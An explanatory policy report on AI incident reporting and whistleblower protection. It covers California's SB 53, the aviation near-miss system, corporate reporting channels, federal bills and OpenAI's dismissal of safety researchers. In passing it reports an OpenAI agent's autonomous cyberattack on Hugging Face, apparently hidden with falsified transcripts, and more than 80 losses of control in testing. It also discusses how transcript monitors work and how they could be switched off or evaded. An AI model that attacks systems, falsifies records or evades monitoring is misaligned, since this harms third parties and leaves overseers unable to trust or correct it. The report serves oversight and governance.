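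- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** An autonomous cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct in the act's definition, and OpenAI's own report calls the capabilities its agents showed a "critical shift" in security. The company could reply that the attack came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state could answer that the act asks whether the risk of such harm increased, and does not require the harm to have happened.

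The attack may therefore have been reportable under the deception heading, but no court has ruled on the question. The state would also need to show that the research model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI describes the model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Snow testified 16 days before METR published its evidence about falsified transcripts. If officials relied on what was public on 10 August, they could not have considered that evidence. If only a later review of the transcripts revealed the deception, OpenAI could also argue that the date of discovery was the date of that review, so its 15 days began then and not on 20 July. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this argument, because it treats a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

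### Reporting near misses

Regulators could learn from events like the June alert before anyone outside the company is harmed. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

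The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting such events in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA runs the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a confidential report.
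2. NASA's analysts may contact the reporter for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person and return a dated receipt.
3. They warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and add the anonymous report to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the reporter can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension.

The immunity covers only inadvertent violations and excludes accidents and crimes. The person must have filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware or should have become aware of it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. Even if they qualify, the FAA can still put the violation on their record.

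ASRS has received more than two million reports. Researchers use them to study causes, and airlines and the FAA use its alerts to correct faults such as confusing charts and procedures. Nobody can say how much of the fall in fatal accidents is due to ASRS, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The reports also can't be used to measure how often a mistake occurs, because people choose whether to send them.

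Immunity encourages companies to report breaches because staying silent is otherwise cheaper. Suppose a company faces a $1 million penalty for an accidental breach that the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering. If the company stays silent, its expected loss is $200,000. If it reports the breach without immunity, it loses $1 million. With immunity, it pays nothing for reporting.

Immunity conflicts with punishment when a company is deciding whether to break a rule. If it can always report afterwards and pay nothing, any gain makes the violation worthwhile (the condition G > q × F becomes G > 0). Immunity for AI companies would therefore have to exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA's does, and probably harm to third parties. With these exclusions, OpenAI could have reported the June alert under immunity, but not the attack on Hugging Face.

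Without such a rule, a company that discloses an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites more than 80 losses of control during testing, a figure OpenAI gave the attorney general's office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Other developers may decide to count such incidents less carefully. METR acknowledges a similar worry about its own work, since a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. It says this worry affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stands by its conclusions.

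An incident-reporting system for AI would also need to specify whom its immunity protects. ASRS protects the individual who made the mistake, while the penalties in SB 53 fall on the company. An engineer who let a dangerous test continue may be more afraid of losing her job than of a state fine, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not specifically protect employees who warn of the risk of a critical incident before one happens, even if they use internal channels.

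Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, so competitors could probably identify the developer from a detailed account of what its agents did. The body receiving the reports could send urgent technical warnings to other developers immediately, and publish a fuller account only when it could combine several similar cases.

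## Setting up an internal reporting channel

An employee who spots a false log entry or a concealed incident often tells the company before anyone else. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies), cites a 2021 report by the SEC, which pays people for information about securities fraud. Three-quarters of the people the SEC had paid had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisation. Only half of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had done so. Both samples largely leave out people whose employers fixed the problem, so the share who try their employer first is probably higher among everyone who reports.

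### Who should receive a report

An engineer who knows that two jobs in the log were really one training run could tell her manager, who would understand the problem at once and could correct the log the same day. But if the manager ordered the run to be split, she would be warning the person responsible.

A compliance office, which checks that the company follows the law and its own rules, can log the report and track what happens to it. Its staff may not be able to judge whether the second job continued the first, so they need technical advisers from outside the team concerned. Human resources (HR) departments have the same weakness. AIWI says in a reply below its campaign announcement, *Call on AI Companies* (2025), that it is "not uncommon" for reports to reach HR staff who don't know how to deal with them, or to go straight to the managers involved.

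Many companies hire an outside firm to run a hotline. The firm can hide the caller's identity, but it normally passes the report to a person the company has chosen. If that person is the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, calling the hotline amounts to reporting to the general counsel.

A committee of non-executive directors can investigate a chief executive. However, it may meet only a few times a year, it relies on management for most of its information, and complaints about expenses and office disputes would soon overwhelm it. A company can avoid overloading the committee by sending most reports to compliance and sending the committee any report that accuses an executive.

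The company should set these routes in advance. Reporting software can prompt the reporter to name the people the report concerns, then hide it from them. If the accused is the chief executive, the general counsel or the head of compliance, the committee can hire a law firm that does no other work for the company. The committee, not an executive, should decide which dates, documents and witnesses the investigation covers.

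### Anonymous or confidential

A confidential reporter gives her name to the recipient, who keeps it from everyone else, while an anonymous reporter gives it to nobody. Investigators can more easily question a confidential reporter and check that she had access to what she describes, but one carelessly forwarded email can expose her. An anonymous reporter doesn't have to trust the recipient, but if the company later dismisses her, she may struggle to prove it knew she had reported.

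Anonymous reporters can still answer follow-up questions if the software gives them a case number and a password for a private mailbox. A company can accept both named and anonymous reports, and let an anonymous reporter identify herself later.

Leaving out a name may not hide a reporter's identity in a small team. Suppose a report mentions a weights file that 12 people knew about and a phone call that nine people joined. If only three people belong to both groups, the manager has three suspects. The recipient can reduce this risk by collecting evidence in a way that doesn't point to the reporter. For example, an investigator checking the split run could request the lineage records of every large job that quarter instead of just those two. This takes longer but reveals much less about who complained.

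Monitoring work computers can also defeat anonymity. Even if a hotline collects no identifying data, an employer that records traffic on its laptops could see who opened the hotline's web page. The company could exclude that page from monitoring and let an outsider check that it has. Staff would still be safer using their own phones at home.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It must be open to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must also:

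- update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response;
- share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter;
- keep a notice of covered employees' rights on display at work at all times, or give each of them written notice at least once a year.

If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But the act doesn't specify who should investigate, so the company could assign the case to someone who works for the accused. LawAI also criticises the act for leaving "reasonable" undefined. A company might let its lawyers or a potentially implicated executive run the process, which could deter staff from using it.

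The definition of a covered employee is unclear too. LawAI thinks it could include a large part of the workforce or only a few members of the safety team. The engineer who started the second training job might not qualify. A company that excludes her makes the remaining reporters easier to identify, because fewer people could have written each report. The act doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who wrote a report.

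In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, but others have probably met the definition since.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. The table compares OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) with AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

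| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Recipients | Managers, compliance, HR, legal or security staff for misconduct; normal discussion or compliance for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive |
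| Anonymity | Hotline with two-way messages, managed by compliance | Reporting software from NAVEX, an outside company |
| Reply to the reporter | Misconduct: acknowledgement within two business days (a target) and an update within 30 days. Safety concerns: notice when the review ends | AIWI mentions no deadline |
| Reports about senior staff | A check for conflicts of interest; the board's audit committee may be told of serious allegations | Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the company's president |
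| Checks on the channel itself | None stated | Continuing monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

Anthropic had policies for other kinds of misconduct but had not published them. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

OpenAI has one process for reports of misconduct and another for AI safety concerns. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anybody broke a law or a policy. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The distinction makes sense when people disagree about how much risk is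 acceptable, because interviewing witnesses can't settle that.

OpenAI's examples of AI safety concerns include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. California requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and OpenAI classes breaches of the law as misconduct, so the same report could be both a safety concern and a misconduct complaint. If OpenAI's leaders knowingly skipped a test that the framework requires, safety reviewers might close the case after finding that the right people made an informed decision, while misconduct investigators would have to determine whether those people broke the law. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by treating every reported breach of the framework as possible misconduct.

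AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the old policy. Compliance staff now coordinate reports, which partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's lawyers ran the channel, but AIWI couldn't tell how independent the compliance team is.

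AIWI also checked the policy for SB 53's requirements and found four missing: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notice to staff of their rights, and a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

As of January 2026, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published their whistleblowing policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google's public code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In a survey, Google gave the institute, an AI safety nonprofit, more details about investigations and confidentiality. Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies, and neither replied.

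### Whether staff know and trust their channels

On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign asking AI companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then evidence of how well their channels work. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) names Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among more than 30 backers. One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

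The campaign argues that staff can't rely on channels they don't know about. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and reports that "a large share" did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. In a separate anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

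AIWI doesn't state how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it chose them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. The interviews therefore show that some staff have these doubts, but not how common the doubts are.

A newer survey by AIWI and Coventry University might provide better evidence. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer. AIWI advises participants not to answer on a work device.

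AIWI tries to exclude impostors from the survey by asking questions that only insiders should be able to answer and by looking for inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet its list of checks includes metadata on how people complete the survey. Reporting channels face the same conflict, because anything that helps confirm an anonymous person is genuine may also help identify her.

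Staff also judge a channel by how the company treats people who raise concerns. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of mishandling information. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) reports that one of the researchers says he lost the company's trust for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The accusation was not about internal reports, but an employee deciding whether to use the hotline may not find that reassuring.

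### Whether internal reports prevent harm

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from other industries. In a 2020 study, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used hotline data from NAVEX covering nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. As quoted by AIWI, the study found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

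In an earlier summary of their research, Stubben and Welch compared companies whose use of internal reporting systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that receives more reports than five in six others. The heavier users had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

Internal reports could cause this difference by letting managers fix a problem before a victim sues or a regulator notices. But well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer rules, in which case more reports and fewer lawsuits would have the same cause. A bad employer may also frighten its staff into silence while giving customers more reasons to sue. The researchers could adjust for size, industry and other measurable differences, but could not easily adjust for how honest a company is.

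Companies with more wrongdoing should receive both more internal reports and more lawsuits, a possible bias that would make reporting look harmful. The study found the opposite, which is some reason to think that reports help. But most hotline complaints are about things like harassment and theft, so the result may not apply to hidden training runs.

Another survey cited by AIWI is less convincing. The compliance company EQS asked more than 1,200 companies about misconduct, and a third of those that had lost money to it said their reporting channels had uncovered over 80% of the damage. But EQS sells reporting software, and the companies were estimating their own losses.

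### How channels fail

If a channel receives no reports, staff probably don't know about it or don't trust it, though the company may have nothing to report. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) cites a dozen employees of AI companies who described staff discussing the risks in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some took their concerns to top executives. If a company's hotline recorded no safety concerns that month, its board would get a misleading picture.

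A channel run by lawyers can fail even when staff use it. AIWI's review of OpenAI's policy quotes the National Whistleblower Center, which warns that company lawyers must serve the company, not the whistleblower, and don't have to pass complaints to the government. Lawyers may also claim their discussions of a report are privileged, meaning a court can't normally force the company to disclose them. The company can reduce this risk by having compliance staff establish the facts and keep their own file, and by asking lawyers only for legal advice.

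Some companies close reports without deciding whether the allegation was true. An investigator might just write "concern noted" or "passed to the relevant team". Every closed file should state what the reporter alleged, which records the investigator checked, and whether the evidence supported the allegation, contradicted it or was inconclusive. If the reporter disagrees, she should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. AIWI found no appeals procedure in OpenAI's policy.

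### What companies should publish

AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases. AI companies could do the same without disclosing any individual report. The figures below describe two invented companies, each with 2,000 employees.

| Measure, for one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | 4 |
| Reports per 100 employees | 2.0 | 0.2 |
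| Closed reports that investigators substantiated | 16 of 36 (44%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Median days to close a report | 25 | 90 |
| Retaliation claims | 2 | 1 |
| Retaliation claims per 100 reports | 5 | 25 |

Company B's directors should be more worried than Company A's, even though Company A received ten times as many reports. In recent years, NAVEX's clients have typically received about 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year, so Company B's staff seem to report unusually rarely. Those who did report waited three months and got nothing.

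Four reports are too few to prove that the investigators are biased. If each report had a 44% chance of being substantiated, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of the four would be. The board could learn more by surveying staff anonymously and reading the four files.

Companies can also manipulate these measures, for example by closing reports without investigating them, which shortens the median time. An outside auditor should therefore read a random sample of closed files. Safety reports also need separate figures, because a company could handle 38 workplace disputes well and ignore the two reports about false training logs.

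### When AI agents do more of the work

If AI agents take over most of the engineering, a violation that 20 people would have known about might have only four human witnesses. If each witness has a 5% chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report falls from 64% to 19%. The agents will leave more logs, but too many for people to read, so companies will need automated monitors to search them. A monitor might detect that an agent changed an entry in the compute ledger, or that two supposedly separate jobs shared a weights file.

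Sending every alert from a transcript monitor to the whistleblowing channel would overwhelm it. Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts a day, ten of which show a real violation. If it catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless transcripts, it produces about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 21 people eight hours. A second, independent check that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine real cases would leave about 18 alerts, nearly half of them real.

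People outside the team that runs the agents could review those 18 and file the credible ones in the same channel as staff reports. Each would get a case number, a deadline and a place in the board's quarterly summary, so the team concerned couldn't quietly dismiss it. The company should count these cases separately from staff reports, because a large number of them could hide that employees have stopped speaking up. SB 53's process covers disclosures by employees, so the company itself would have to extend these rules to cases raised by monitors.

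The threat of dismissal can't silence an automated monitor, but its managers can change its settings or switch it off. The company should therefore log every change to the monitor and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the log with an outsider. Even then, if leaders ordered the split training run and configured the monitor to accept it, the run might go unreported unless someone who knew about the order came forward.

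A system that reads staff messages to find misconduct could also discourage staff from reporting it, because a manager could use the system to help work out who wrote an anonymous report, perhaps by comparing writing styles. The company would need to bar the system from the reporting channel's files, forbid searches for a reporter's identity, and log every search so that an auditor can check whether anyone has tried.

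## Protecting employees who report

If a manager works out who wrote an anonymous report, the reporter has to rely on the law and her employer's promises. To learn what happens to whistleblowers, Beri and Baker studied 30 cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable ones kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers.

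The whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57–67% of the cases. Beri and Baker give a range because it was sometimes unclear whether retaliation had occurred. They counted none of the unclear cases as retaliation for the lower figure and all of them for the upper. Harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%) were the most common forms, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and improved those of 17–30%. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third had a grudge.

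An employee at an AI firm can't treat these figures as her own odds of retaliation. Lists of famous whistleblowers probably exaggerate how often retaliation happens, because dismissals attract more press coverage than quietly corrected logs. The lists also leave out people who stayed silent because they feared retaliation. Even without these biases, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

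Many whistleblowers report first to a manager and later to a regulator. They need protection at both stages, but some laws protect them only when they report to the regulator.

### Who, about what, to whom and with what remedy

Whether a law protects an employee depends on who she is, what she reports, whom she tells and what she can recover if her employer retaliates. A problem with any one of these can leave her unprotected. A contractor with perfect evidence may have no protection because the law doesn't cover contractors, and an engineer who takes her report to a journalist will usually have none either.

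| Law | Who | About what | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | California's attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, interim court order, legal fees |
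| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Several kinds of fraud, and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, trainees, shareholders and people who help them | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Set by each member state |

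California law protects the engineer who exposes the split training run fairly well. Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of state law, including SB 53, whether or not she is one of SB 53's covered employees. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but she doesn't have to be right. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under a related section of the code, a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

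Section 1102.5 does not protect independent contractors, or employees who report something dangerous but lawful. SB 53 protects covered employees who report lawful dangers, but only if the danger could reach the act's threshold for catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). A safety researcher might believe that an unreleased model could help someone disable a hospital's systems and kill 20 people. If keeping the model breaks no law, neither statute clearly protects her when she warns the state.

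SB 53 sets a stricter test for protection from retaliation than for use of the internal channel. An employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, which requires only that she honestly believe what she reports. The ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, so the facts she knew must also justify her belief. Someone who honestly but carelessly misread a log could use the channel without the act protecting her from retaliation. A company could protect these employees by promising not to retaliate against anyone who makes an honest report.

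The $10,000 penalty is too small to deter a large developer. The employee can also sue for lost pay and other damages, which may come to much more, but she has to find a lawyer and may wait years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues call state penalties "wholly insufficient deterrents" in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a July 2026 analysis of a bill in Congress. They propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

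### What the securities cases decided

Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank would help an AI company's employee only in some cases, because hiding a training run from California isn't securities fraud, though it might be if the company assured investors that it was following the rules. Two Supreme Court decisions about these laws still show how much an employee's protection depends on whom she tells and what she has to prove.

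Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint. The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the SEC at once, even if they would prefer to let their employer fix the problem.

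In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities, had told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew it. UBS dismissed him, and a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that under Sarbanes-Oxley an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. This made cases easier to win, because employees can seldom prove a manager's motive. But in 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial for Murray over how the judge had explained "contributing" to the jury.

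### Reporting to the European AI Office

The EU directive covers more people than the American laws and shifts more of the burden of proof to the employer. Once a whistleblower shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for what it did. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent.

The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It doesn't protect a report of danger unless the danger involves a breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but the directive works through the national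 laws of EU countries, so it probably wouldn't help her if her employer dismissed her in California.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a federal bill (S. 1792) in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

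- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness through which someone could steal advanced AI technology.

Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone in the company with power to act. A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Her employer couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force her into arbitration first.

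The second item is the main advance, because it covers lawful conduct and has no threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that federal employees have had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers for decades. But Gitau and colleagues would delete the words about failing to respond appropriately, because they fear the phrase would give employers an easy defence. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and the employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate.

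The bill has other gaps. The only legal violations it covers are federal ones, so the engineer who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to argue that the hidden run was also a specific danger. It also leaves out people the developer doesn't pay, such as the METR staff who investigated OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They also want it to mention equity, since courts haven't settled whether an employee can recover unvested shares. If an engineer earning $400,000 a year lost her job for a year, double back pay would be $800,000, which wouldn't replace $2 million in shares.

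The bill would require an employee to complain to the Department of Labor before she can sue. It borrows the complaint procedures of an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days to file. The six-year period described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies only to the lawsuit. Unless Congress changes the text, an employee who waited a year to complain might lose her claim.

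Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he could see no downside to the bill, except that it may not go far enough. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

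### Confidentiality agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise.

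That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's other agreements. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that staff needed the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and had to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, to set up anonymous channels, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. The Institute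 for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms helped persuade lawmakers to act. SB 53 has since banned frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the reports it protects, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. No American law has adopted the letter's request to protect staff who go public after other channels have failed.

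A confidentiality agreement can silence employees even if no court would enforce it, because few of them know it is unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 therefore bans companies from impeding reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements, whether or not the agreements silence anyone. Sayidali and colleagues note that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. The federal AI bill would let an employee defeat such an agreement in court but wouldn't punish the company for writing it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add an equivalent of the SEC rule, which would help employees who are still deciding whether to report.

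### Which records an employee may take or show

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also disclose one in a sealed court filing. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or non-profit organisations such as METR, or warnings about dangers that break no law. California's section 1102.5 also doesn't apply to action that employers take against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets or legal advice.

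The right to disclose a document doesn't always include the right to copy it. American courts tend to consider how the employee got the document, whether they needed it for their report and who else saw it. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a defence contractor's claim against Mary Cafasso, a former employee who had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of its files. The court thought she had taken far more than her fraud allegations justified.

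An engineer can report the split run without handing over the weights, the training code or any customer's data. She could give the attorney general the two job numbers, their dates and the hash of the weights file they shared, and say where the log is. If the company has deposited fingerprints of its log with an outsider, she also has less reason to copy the log in case someone edits it. She would be wise to ask a lawyer who doesn't work for the company before copying anything.

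### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. On 8 October, the week after the dismissals, they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing, and to protect open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. They also warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

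Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

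Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him denying this and inviting the company to send the three any specific concerns in writing. He expected no reply because he considered the reasons a pretext. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances.

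OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It agreed with the letter that monitoring is important, and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, because it prefers to keep employment matters private.

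Later that month, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them. It found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not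 properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to the letter, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but members of a minority party can't compel a company to answer. In January, the Democrats will take control of the House, and its committees will gain the power to subpoena OpenAI's records. Lau and colleagues report that the party's oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

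OpenAI has faced similar accusations before. In April 2024 it reportedly dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections.

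### The case for protecting secrets

AI companies have good reasons to punish leaks. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trained its latest model, and a foreign government could use details of the company's security to steal the weights. Publishing an unfixed weakness in a monitoring system could help people or AI agents evade the system. Staff may also misjudge what is sensitive, since a fact that seems harmless can be useful to someone who already knows related details.

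Safety work depends on confidentiality too. A company that couldn't trust its staff with secrets would probably tell fewer of them about dangerous test results, leaving fewer potential witnesses. It might also give outside investigators less access. OpenAI is therefore right that it needs "a high degree of trust", and requiring staff to use approved channels when they communicate with outsiders is reasonable in itself.

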